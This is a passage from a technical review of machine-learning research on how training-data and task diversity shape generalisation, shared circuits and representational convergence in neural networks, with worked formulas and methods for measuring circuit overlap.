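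Network size also affected the delay. With 50 tokens, the standard network had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy converged, and the rate didn't rise until training had run about 6.5 times as long. A smaller network, with two layers and half a million weights, took longer to learn the task but already had a flip rate of 96% when its accuracy converged. Li and Webb think it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. That fits the evidence from regression and Markov chains that larger networks can learn a general method later, or never learn it.

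The architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb trained a plain MLP, which has no attention, on the 10,000-token version, and its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. Tying tokens to roles lowered the flip rate in MLPs, as it had in transformers. The transformer learned faster, reaching full accuracy after about 20,000 steps, compared with about 40,000 for the MLP. How an MLP implements the abstract roles is still unknown.

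A second task gave similar but weaker results. The network reads a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall". It does this by giving each name and its attribute a shared identifier, and intervening on the identifier can make it answer with the other person's attribute. The intervention worked 100% of the time when tokens could serve as either names or attributes, but only 44% of the time when every token had a fixed role.

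### Why variety weakens a shortcut

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, analysed mathematically whether gradient descent learns a rule or a shortcut. In their task, a trigger token appears twice, and the network must output the token that followed its first appearance. An induction head can do this by matching the second trigger to the first. But in the training data, the number $\ell$ of filler tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the two triggers, so the answer is always midway between the start of the sequence and the second trigger. If $\ell$ is 3, for example, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. A network can learn to attend from position 9 to position 5, and between the corresponding positions for every other $\ell$ in the training data, and so get every training example right without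 matching any tokens.

Kawata and colleagues showed that a single large step of gradient descent builds both solutions into the attention weights. Each value of $\ell$ strengthens its own positional link, whereas every sequence with the same trigger strengthens the same match between its two appearances. If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with distance $\ell$, the strongest positional link has, relative to the match, a strength of about

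$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

$R$ is 1 with a single distance and about 0.27 with distances from 3 to 8 in equal shares. The network learns the induction head and handles unequally spaced sequences when $R$ is low enough, but fails on some of them when $R$ is too high. Each extra distance weakens the shortcut by dividing it among more positions, but does not weaken the general mechanism.

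More trigger tokens have the opposite effect, making the general solution harder to learn. In this network, the match for each trigger is a separate entry in the weights, so with ten triggers each match gets a tenth of the training signal. The value of $R$ below which the network generalises falls in proportion. A larger vocabulary, however, helped the networks that Li and Webb trained. The two results are compatible if variety weakens whichever solution has to learn each case separately, which in the ABA task was the solution based on particular tokens.

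The proof applies to a one-layer network whose input already includes the identity of the previous token. Kawata and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer in the usual way, and it too moved from the shortcut to the general solution, but less abruptly.

### New examples and new constructions

A dataset can grow much larger without gaining the variety that a particular generalisation needs. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) shows this with COGS, a set of English sentences that a network must translate into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" appear only as the object of the verb, while the test sentences use such phrases as the subject, as in "The pizza in the oven burned."

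The small transformers got about 2% of these test sentences right. Adding 60% more training sentences by swapping words in the existing ones did not help, but adding other kinds of noun phrase did. Phrases like "a dog eating a bone", used as both subject and object, raised accuracy to 17%. Adjectives then raised it to 26%, relative clauses to 55% and plurals to 69%. New verb tenses, which make the data more varied but add nothing to noun phrases, raised it only to 73%, a change well within the variation between runs. Two invented noun-phrase constructions raised it to 92%, even though the construction under test never appeared as a subject in training.

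Adding one kind of variety can also reduce the benefit of another. Moisio and colleagues held the size of another dataset roughly constant while varying how many verbs and verb-phrase constructions it contained. With 90 extra verbs, networks used a held-out verb correctly 93% of the time. When the data also included 90 extra verb-phrase constructions, this fell to 76%, probably because each construction now had fewer examples. With only 10 extra verbs, adding the same constructions raised accuracy from 3% to 14%. All of these results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the networks formed one circuit for all noun phrases or several that happened to cover the test.

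### How far apart the tasks are

The number of tasks also doesn't measure how much they differ. Two regression tasks with nearly the same weights count as much as two with opposite weights. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* separates the number of tasks from their spread by treating each task as a direction in space, or a point on a sphere, and drawing the training tasks from a cap around one central direction. A cap that extends 180 degrees from its centre covers the whole sphere.

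The threshold described earlier was about 120 degrees. Networks trained on narrower caps did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on caps wider than the threshold had about the same error in every direction, even 175 degrees from the centre. An ideal statistical method that assumed every task came from the cap could not do this, because its best answer to a task outside the cap would always be some task inside it. The networks generalised because they did not fully specialise to their training distribution.

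The threshold was near 120 degrees both in the ten-dimensional space of the main experiments, where a 120-degree cap covers about 94% of the sphere's surface, and in three dimensions, where it covers only 75%. This suggests that the threshold doesn't simply mark the point at which the networks have seen nearly every task. It rose to about 135 degrees when the targets were noisy or the task was classification. Spreading the *inputs* over a cap, with the tasks drawn from the whole sphere, produced another, less distinct transition near 105 degrees.

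The number of tasks still matters. A grid of 480 networks, trained on 4 to 2,048 tasks from caps of 12 different widths, showed three regimes. Networks trained on too few tasks memorised them and failed on new tasks, even inside the cap. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks nearby but not distant ones. Only networks trained on many tasks from a wide cap generalised everywhere. The boundary for distant tasks ran diagonally across the grid, so more tasks could partly compensate for a narrower cap, and a wider cap for fewer tasks.

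### More tasks or the right task

Regression tasks are all of one kind. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used different kinds of tasks that involve the same objects. They created 16 training tasks on integers, such as multiplication and reversing digits, and 32 on permutations. They trained small networks on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks and looked for signs of more general learning.

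One sign came from linear probes, which are linear formulas fitted to a frozen network's activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. Meng and colleagues fitted probes to predict the answers to tasks the network had never trained on. In transformers, the average $R^2$ for integers rose from 0.200 after training on one task to 0.371 after 16. MLPs showed no such trend, and the researchers do not know why. This difference casts some doubt on Li and Webb's finding that architecture hardly matters, but the flip rate tests whether a network uses information, while a successful probe shows only that the information is present.

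The gains for permutations were smaller. $R^2$ rose from 0.207 with one task to 0.308 with eight, then fell to 0.301 with 16. A transformer with random weights scored 0.215, so training on one task gave no improvement, and training on eight raised $R^2$ by about 0.09.

*Facts in Stats* (2025) reports a starker contrast in experiments that retrained only the output layer of a language model. If the model had been pretrained on data with little diversity, a new output layer trained on diverse data could not restore generalisation, which suggests that the earlier layers lacked the necessary features. After diverse pretraining, a new output layer could reach perfect performance even when it was trained on data with little diversity. However, the features learned in pretraining deteriorated when the rest of the network was also trained on the less diverse data.

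Better features did not reliably help the integer networks learn new tasks. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned them on 20 examples of "predecessor", which asks for $n-1$. A transformer pretrained on eight tasks then got 72% of new cases right, compared with 0.3% for one pretrained on four tasks and 0% for one that started from random weights. But most of the apparent benefit of diversity came from one closely related task, "successor", which asks for $n+1$. It was among the eight tasks but not the four, and pretraining on the other seven gave only 17%.

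Transfer to other tasks was poor. After the same eight-task pretraining and 20 examples, accuracy was 8% on modular addition, under 1% on least common multiples and 0% on sorting, even though Meng and colleagues had chosen each task because it was related to particular training tasks.

Accuracy on predecessor was 21% after pretraining on 16 tasks, compared with 72% after pretraining on eight. Every network had the same number of training steps, so doubling the number of tasks halved the examples of each, and the networks learned some tasks badly as a result. Accuracy on addition, for example, fell from 86% with eight tasks to 35% with 16. When Meng and colleagues doubled the training so that each task had as many examples as in the eight-task runs, accuracy on predecessor rose only to 36%, so having fewer examples per task explains only part of the drop. It cannot explain the effect of removing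 successor, because the other seven tasks then had more examples each.

On permutations, accuracy after fine-tuning on 20 examples rose from 17% to 34% as the number of pretraining tasks increased from one to 16. Networks that started from random weights also reached 34%, but with a higher learning rate. When both groups used the same rate, the networks pretrained on 16 tasks led by about 12 percentage points at the low rate and 3 at the high one. The apparent benefit of broad pretraining here therefore depends heavily on which learning rates are compared.

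### The diversity hypothesis of 2020

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made an early version of the claim that diverse data shape a network's internal features. It proposed that a network will usually develop interpretable features at one level of abstraction, such as objects, "if and only if" its training data vary enough at that level. Hilton and colleagues studied a network that plays CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which a character dodges saws and enemies to reach a coin at the right-hand end. In one layer, they found features that responded to coins, saws and enemies, whose positions the game randomises. Lower layers seemed to have memorised the game's few colour patterns, and the features in higher layers were hard to interpret.

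To test this, they trained networks on different numbers of levels, and two researchers judged how many of each network's features were interpretable. The averages were as follows.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels. The interpretability judgements were noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher counted 52.5% of the features as interpretable and the other counted 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess how many levels a network had seen, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

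Later results count against the strict claim that interpretable features develop only if the training data are diverse. Hilton and colleagues reasoned that without diverse data a network has no incentive to develop general features, which are the ones people can interpret. But the networks that Li and Webb trained with 50 tokens eventually developed abstract roles, and the smallest did so as soon as it had learned the task. In this case, low diversity delayed the general solution but did not prevent it. However, an abstract role is not quite the same as an interpretable feature, and 50 tokens still allow about 11 million prompts, so the data were hardly uniform.

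The "if" half is weaker, and Hilton and colleagues never expected it to hold strictly, because a feature also has to be relevant to the task. They tried to make the low-level features easier to visualise by giving the game randomly generated graphics and adding noise to the images, but this made no difference. They suspected that simple visual shortcuts still worked. The condition that diversity must be at the right level of abstraction has held up better. It fits the COGS results, where new noun phrases helped with a noun-phrase test and new verb tenses did not.

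CoinRun later provided a clear example of training data that varied in the wrong way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained on randomly generated levels in which the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was somewhere else, they often missed it and ran to the end of the level. Going right had always worked in training, whatever the layout. Placing the coin at random in more of the training levels made this less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents learned to collect the coin anywhere even if they had seen it only in the rightmost fifth of the level during training.

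## Why many tasks might force a shared computation, and why they might not

A network can learn the same general rule for addition several times, with one circuit for prices, another for dates and a third for word problems. The second of the five claims is that broad training makes this duplication unlikely, because the network will learn the rule once and use it wherever a task requires addition. The argument has three premises: fewer internal solutions work for many tasks than for a few, a shared circuit uses less of the network's capacity than several separate ones, and new tasks can build on features the network already has.

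### More tasks leave fewer solutions

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that separately trained networks increasingly represent the world in similar ways, even when one learns from images and another from text. Under one proposed explanation, the multitask scaling hypothesis, each task rules out some internal representations, so the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work for all of them. On this view, predicting text is many tasks at once, since the next word may depend on grammar in one sentence and on arithmetic in another.

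Let $S_i$ be the set of weight settings with which a given network performs task $i$ well. The settings that work for all $N$ tasks are those in the overlap

$$S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_N$$

Adding a task can shrink this overlap but never enlarge it.

A network trained on several tasks needs a solution that works for all of them, but this leaves open what those solutions look like. Suppose a network is given two numbers and must output their sum. It can discard the numbers once it has added them. If it must also output their difference, it has to keep enough information to recover both numbers, so the second task restricts what the network can represent. If it must also output their average, it could halve the sum it already has, or add the numbers again with different weights. Both solutions work for all three tasks. The hypothesis therefore gives a reason to expect networks to keep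 the same information, but not yet to expect them to compute each thing only once.

A larger network widens this gap because it has more possible weight settings, including many with duplicate circuits. Huh and colleagues ask what would stop a model with a billion weights from learning an overly complicated representation of its own. They answer with a further hypothesis, that deep networks are biased towards simple solutions and that the bias gets stronger with size. In large networks, then, the argument depends on simplicity bias at least as much as on the number of tasks.

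*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) puts more emphasis on the tasks. In its theory, networks converge on a shared representation as long as the tasks together cover the underlying variables in the data. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports such convergence in a controlled test with seven tasks. Huh and colleagues think that limits on energy or computing power could favour shortcuts in special-purpose systems and so drive their representations apart. But the 2024 paper suggests that such limits could suppress superfluous activity and bring representations closer together.

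### Sharing saves weight

Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, gives a network a reason to economise. With it, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{error}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses weight decay, the penalty on large weights, to explain grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to solve new ones. The paper calls a circuit efficient if it can strongly favour an answer with small weights. Even when a circuit gets every training example right, more confident answers still reduce the error term, so gradient descent keeps strengthening the circuit while weight decay shrinks its weights. A more efficient circuit produces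 more confident answers with weights of the same size, so it ends up stronger once the two effects balance, and the less efficient circuit shrinks.

A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because it has more to store, while a general circuit's efficiency stays the same. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size above which the general circuit is more efficient. To test this, they took networks that had already grokked and trained them further on much smaller datasets. The networks went back to memorising and failed on new examples, even though they had started with a working general circuit. Near the critical size, a network generalised only partially, with 83% accuracy on new examples.

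Those experiments compare two circuits for the same task, but the reasoning extends to several tasks that need the same intermediate result. Suppose a separate circuit for each task costs $c$. Alternatively, the network can build one shared core at a cost of $s$ and connect each task to it with an adapter that costs $a$. For $n$ tasks, the separate circuits cost $nc$ and the shared arrangement costs $s + na$. If $c$ is greater than $a$, sharing is cheaper when

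$$n > \frac{s}{c-a}$$

Suppose a separate circuit takes $c = 10$ units of capacity, a shared circuit takes $s = 30$, and each task's adapter takes $a = 4$. Separate circuits and sharing then need the same capacity at five tasks. For six tasks, separate circuits need 60 units and sharing needs 54. For 100 tasks, they need 1,000 and 430. But if an adapter takes as much capacity as a separate circuit, sharing never saves any, however many tasks there are. Large adapters might explain why, in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, functions with different inputs and outputs shared few weights even when the functions were alike.

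In a very simple network, one can calculate the saving exactly. Suppose $n$ tasks all need the same feature, which the network computes with a weight $w$ and passes to each task with a weight $b$, where $wb$ must equal 1. A separate circuit costs at least $w^2 + b^2 = 2$, so $n$ of them cost $2n$. A shared circuit costs

$$w^2 + nb^2 = w^2 + \frac{n}{w^2}$$

which is smallest when $w^2 = \sqrt{n}$ and then comes to $2\sqrt{n}$. For 100 tasks, that is 20 instead of 200. Splitting the shared feature into two half-strength copies, each serving all the tasks, leaves the total at $2\sqrt{n}$. Weight decay in this example therefore penalises separate circuits for separate tasks but not duplicates that every task uses, and a network could have a great deal of both sharing and redundancy.

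Varma and colleagues predict that the strength of weight decay does not affect the critical dataset size, as long as there is some weight decay. Raventós and colleagues, however, found that weight decay lowered the number of regression tasks a network needed before it learned a general method. These results are compatible because in grokking, the memorising and general circuits both already fit the training data, so only their relative efficiency matters. In the regression experiments, memorising fits the training data better than the general method does, but stronger weight decay can outweigh that advantage.

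Sharing can also reduce the data needed for each task. The PhD thesis *Learning Internal Representations* (2019) analyses a learner with one representation for all tasks and a separate part for each. If the representation is much harder to learn than the separate parts, learning $n$ tasks together can reduce the examples needed per task by a factor of up to $n$. Suppose the representation takes 10,000 examples to learn and each separate part takes 100. One task alone needs 10,100 examples, but 100 tasks together need only about 200 each. The thesis builds the sharing into the learner, so its analysis doesn't show that an ordinary network would start to share.

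### Building on what is already there

The totals in the example above are for two finished designs, but gradient descent changes existing weights a little at a time. If a shared core already exists, a new task needs only an adapter, which adds 4 to the total, whereas a separate circuit would add 10, so sharing adds less from the first new task onwards. Transformers make this reuse easy because what one layer writes to the residual stream remains available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

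The order of learning can also make a shared computation less likely. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model learns arithmetic and calculus at the same time. Calculus requires some arithmetic, but early in training the model's arithmetic is too unreliable to build on, so training may produce a separate set of rough arithmetic rules just for calculus. Kumar and colleagues expect that merging the two later would be difficult, if it is possible at all, because it would mean reorganising weights that already work.

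A feature's position in the network can also prevent tasks from sharing it. Within a single pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If a sum first appears in layer 20 and another task needs it in layer 10, the network has to compute it separately in an earlier layer, however long ago it learned the first circuit.

### A network with room for every circuit

A large enough network could hold a separate circuit for every task in its training data. Lack of space would not force it to share circuits between tasks, so any sharing would need another cause.

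Even in a network large enough for separate circuits, weight decay would favour sharing, because it penalises nonzero weights and each extra circuit adds to the penalty. This pressure is only as strong as the penalty, and without weight decay it disappears, unless gradient descent has its own bias towards simplicity.

Learning speed would also favour sharing, because a circuit that serves 50 tasks receives a training signal from all of them. The induction circuit that Gibson and colleagues studied had much the same advantage over memorised tables. This advantage does not depend on a shortage of space, but it can disappear if the general rule is hard to learn. A crude rule that works only for prices may be good enough long before a general adder is, and then little error is left on prices to train the adder.

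Needing less data per task is a weaker incentive to learn a shared circuit than it first appears. Gradient descent reduces errors on the training examples, and if a rare task has only ten, a large network can do that by memorising them. A shared circuit would do better on new examples, but these don't affect training. The incentive is stronger if most training examples appear only once, because memorising one then does little to help with the next.

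A network with separate circuits also needs a way to select the right one, since ordinary text is not labelled by task. If it has one adder for prices and another for dates, it has to detect whether a number is a price or a date. If this selection adds $r$ per task to the total for separate circuits, the break-even point falls to $s/(c + r - a)$. With $r = 2$ in the earlier example, sharing becomes worthwhile from the fourth task instead of the sixth.

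Spare capacity therefore removes one reason to share a computation but leaves several others, whose strength depends on the data and the training procedure. Some evidence suggests that these can be slow to take effect. Li and Webb trained two networks of different sizes on the ABA task with 50 tokens. The larger network kept relying on particular tokens long after it had reached full accuracy, while the smaller one had already developed abstract roles by that point.

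### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations rather than shared circuits. In a fractured representation, the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, each for a different context. In an entangled one, mechanisms that should be independent affect each other, so changing a person's hair colour in an image might also change the foliage in the background. The ideal is a unified factored representation, with one mechanism for each concept and no interference between concepts.

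Their main evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. Each neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, so we can see what the neuron computes.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user picked one or more of 15 pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm altered and combined the networks behind them to produce the next 15. One resulting picture was a skull, and Kumar and colleagues converted its network into a standard layered form. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it to draw the same skull. After 100,000 steps of gradient descent, its picture looked identical to the original.

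Inside the bred network, left–right symmetry is present from the early layers onward, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes and mouth. The trained network shows no such symmetry until its output layer, and it draws the two sides of the skull with separate patchworks of features. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network such changes produce meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple.

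The skull's ancestry also supports the idea that later features can build on those learned early. Symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th rounds of breeding, long before the picture looked like a skull, and the later features inherited it.

One objection is that the trained network might represent symmetry in combinations of neurons, which pictures of single neurons would miss. Kumar and colleagues looked for such combinations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most, but the resulting pictures were only slightly more orderly. Kumar and colleagues also changed the weights along random directions, a test that does not depend on treating single neurons as the features. The trained network's skull still broke up, while the bred network's skull still changed in meaningful ways. These results make the objection less plausible but don't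 rule it out, because there are many other possible combinations.

A more serious limitation is that each network learned only one picture, while the argument for sharing is about many tasks. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network to draw two skulls, then four, then many more, to see whether it begins to represent their common symmetry, but they leave this to future work. The bred networks are also a few successes from a long process of human selection, so they show that a unified representation is possible, but not how often to expect training to find one. Kumar and colleagues also don't blame gradient descent alone. They cite a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm, set to reproduce given pictures, produced more bloated networks than people had found by breeding.

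For language models, the evidence is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the wrong total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. Kumar and colleagues take this as clear evidence of separate counting algorithms. The errors could also come from a faulty adapter that gives a sound, shared adding core less reliable numbers when the objects are animals. GPT-4 gets both sums right, but its counting may now be unified, or it may have separate mechanisms that both work.

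A transformer trained on a huge number of moves in the board game Othello learned to track the state of the board using many narrow rules. One of them applied only when a player had just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied. The large dataset was not enough to make the transformer learn one general rule for flipping pieces.

### Removing duplicates and rewarding regularity

Some of the disorder in the picture networks may be redundancy that hides simpler features. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found pairs of neurons in the same layer with nearly identical activations, removed one of each pair, retrained the network, and repeated the process. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining features were more clearly symmetric. Other pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not make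 the symmetry clearer.

Do and colleagues scored each network by the share of its weights that they could change slightly without making the picture unrecognisable to an AI judge. Three standard pruning methods scored zero on the skull, butterfly and apple. Removing near-duplicates gave scores of 5% to 7%, and better training methods raised them. The score peaked at a different number of layers for each picture and fell quickly with more or fewer layers, so a larger network may be less orderly than a smaller one. The score is only indirect evidence of reuse, because a picture could survive damage without any two parts of it depending on the same circuit.

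Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to produce unified representations during training. They attached a second network that compresses the main network's activations, in some versions to just two numbers, and then tries to reconstruct them. The main network minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

so it pays a penalty for activations that the second network cannot reconstruct. The second network learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best, which prevents it from adapting to the irregular ones.

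With this method, gradient descent could produce butterfly networks with more symmetric features, though not in every run. One of the resulting networks has many regular neurons that duplicate one another. Features can therefore be regular without being unified, and a penalty on irregularity can leave plenty of redundancy.

Sheppard and colleagues also tested the method on grokking. They trained small transformers on half of the 9,312 possible problems in division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96, and counted the steps until accuracy on the other half reached 99%. With weight decay, the best version of the method reduced the median from 98,000 steps to 8,000. Without weight decay, the median fell from 1,255,000 to 11,000, about 114 times faster, although two of the eight runs did not reach 99% within 4 million steps. Each step also takes more computation because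 the method trains a second network.

A second network with fixed random weights made grokking up to three times faster in the runs with weight decay, so any tight constraint on the activations seems to provide some of the benefit. The experiment links regular activations to faster generalisation, but it involves only one kind of problem, so it cannot show whether different tasks share a circuit. The method also requires fixed-length inputs, and Sheppard and colleagues have not yet tried it on large language models.

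Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, *Neural networks are already clean*, as suggesting that networks' representations are easier to understand than researchers had thought. They find the evidence from language models mixed. Researchers have found regular geometric structures for colours, days of the week and counting, but GPT-5 became 18.3% worse at following instructions when prompts were reworded without changing their meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that representations may be more unified for topics with plenty of training data and more fractured for topics with little. If they are right, a model would have the fewest shared circuits in rare, specialised subjects, where people might most want to fine-tune it.

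### What convergence between networks can show

If the multitask scaling hypothesis is right, more capable networks should have more similar representations. To test this, Huh and colleagues took a set of items, such as photographs with captions, and found each item's nearest neighbours in the representations of two models. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with much left to explain.

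Larger models can also look more alike by chance, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Many similarity measures give unrelated representations a score above zero, and that score rises with the number of dimensions. Depth can also raise the score, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the best score is likely to be higher for the deeper models even if none of the layers are related.

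Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, for example by pairing photographs with the wrong captions, and repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. This shows how high a score can get by chance. If $T$ is the real score and $q$ is a level that shuffled data rarely exceed, the corrected score is

$$\max\left(\frac{T-q}{1-q},\,0\right)$$

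A score of 0.30 with a chance level of 0.20, for instance, becomes 0.125.

After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for measures that compare the overall arrangement of the items. The models still agreed on which items were nearest neighbours, but not on how close they were. The chance level for nearest-neighbour agreement between a single pair of layers depends only on the number of neighbours and items, and is 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,001 items.

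*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) responds that this comparison changes two things at once. The measures that lost their trend compare the whole arrangement, but they also depend on exact distances or similarities, which the neighbour measure ignores. The paper therefore introduces a measure of the whole arrangement that ignores exact distances. It joins all the items with the shortest possible set of links and counts how many links two models share. With the same correction for chance, agreement on these links also tended to increase with model capacity. Requiring the distances to match as well weakened agreement for both neighbours and links, and flattened the trend. The two groups agree that exact distances converge much less, but disagree about whether the convergence is only local.

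Even perfect agreement between two networks would not show that either one reuses a circuit. Suppose a layer represents each item by a list of numbers $h$, and we replace $h$ with two copies, $(h, h)$. Every distance grows by the same factor, $\sqrt{2}$, so each item keeps the same neighbours and the layer's neighbour score against any other network doesn't change. If one task then used only the first copy and another task used only the second, the tasks would share nothing, but the score would still be the same.

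Convergence provides some indirect support for the second claim. If networks trained for different purposes arrive at similar representations, one representation could probably serve both purposes. But a single network trained for both might still compute that representation twice. Only an intervention inside the network can show whether it does.

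## How to tell whether two tasks share a circuit

Suppose a researcher has found one circuit that a model uses to add prices and another that it uses to add dates. The simplest comparison is to count the units they share. A stronger test is to corrupt everything outside the prices circuit and check whether the model can still add dates. A still stronger test is to remove the prices circuit and measure how much worse the model gets at adding dates, because this shows whether it normally depends on those units. The strongest evidence would show that the shared part does the same job in both tasks.

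### Counting shared units

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of units that two circuits share divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two circuits of 100 units each share 78 units, they contain 122 different units between them, so their Jaccard index is 78/122, or about 0.64. A paper could describe this pair as overlapping by 78% or 64%, depending on the measure.

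Chance also produces some overlap. Suppose a network has 1,000 units and each circuit is a random 100 of them. On average the two circuits share 10 units out of 190, which gives an index of about 0.05. For random circuits that each contain a fraction $p$ of the units, the expected index is roughly

$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

and it rises to about 0.18 when each circuit contains 30% of the network.

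This baseline is too low if the method for finding circuits favours one kind of unit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied Gemma 2 2B, which has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks. One of their methods selected about 24 components for each task, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, so choosing the blocks at random would give an index of about 0.86. The average overlap between tasks was 0.83 and 0.88 in the two versions of Gemma they tested. Both values are far above 0.05, but selecting mostly MLP blocks would produce roughly the same overlap by itself.

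The Jaccard index is also lower when two circuits differ in size. If a circuit of 20 units lies entirely inside a circuit of 100, the index is only 0.2. For this reason, *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which studies how protein language models detect repeated sequences, also measures how much of one circuit lies inside the other.

The measured overlap also depends on whether we compare components or edges. Two tasks can use the same attention heads but connect them differently, so they may share many components and few edges. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that in its larger models, the overlap between tasks stayed high for components but fell for edges. It attributes this to larger models spreading a task over many equivalent paths.

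### Running one task on another task's circuit

A large overlap with a known circuit does not guarantee that a circuit preserves the model's performance. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) compared two fast methods for finding circuits. Both produced circuits that shared most of their components with known ones, but one method's circuits often preserved the model's performance better. Hanna et al. therefore argue that comparisons between circuits should measure this property, called faithfulness.

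To test whether task B's circuit is enough for task A, a researcher runs the model on A and corrupts every edge outside B's circuit. $F(A,B)$ is the share of the behaviour that B's circuit recovers, calculated as for activation patching, where 1 matches the whole model and 0 is no better than corrupting everything. A's own circuit may not recover everything either, so *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) divides $F(A,B)$ by $F(A,A)$. If the prices circuit recovers 0.6 of the performance on dates and the dates circuit recovers 0.8, the corrected score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

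In the protein models, the circuit for approximate repeats contained much of the circuits for the other kinds of repeat. Its faithfulness on those tasks was also above 1, so it was sufficient for all of them. This is much stronger evidence of sharing than the overlap alone.

One circuit can be enough for two tasks without containing a mechanism they share. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) showed this with addition and entity binding. In the entity-binding task, a model reads which object is in which box and must then name the contents of one box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition. Each circuit scored much lower on the other task, so by this test the two tasks use different mechanisms.

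Rai and colleagues then searched for a single circuit using an equal mixture of examples from both tasks. This circuit, the same size as the other two, scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both of the original circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, so it had mostly combined two mechanisms. In the extreme case, a "circuit" that includes the whole network is faithful to every task, so this test means little unless each circuit is small and comes from one task alone.

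The test is also easy to make too lenient. Many studies keep every connection that leaves a selected component, including connections that the search did not select. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this practice raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with keeping only the selected connections.

### Removing circuits in six tasks and five models

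Li and Subramani's study is the most direct test of whether a circuit belongs to one task. They tested five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with between 2.6 and 4 billion weights. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the John-and-Mary sentences described earlier, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

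Patching every unit separately would take too long, so they used two faster methods that estimate the effect of patching each one. EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, multiplies the change in a unit's activation between the clean and corrupted prompts by the sensitivity of the answer to that activation. It averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts, because the sensitivity at a single point can be near zero even when a large change in the activation would affect the answer. RelP uses a similar product but calculates the sensitivity with modified rules, which are designed to keep the total credit the same as it passes back from layer to layer.

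For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani kept the highest-scoring 10% of units. They defined the task's circuit as the units kept for at least half of the examples. They did this once with components as the units and once with individual MLP neurons, of which each model has about 229,000 to 350,000.

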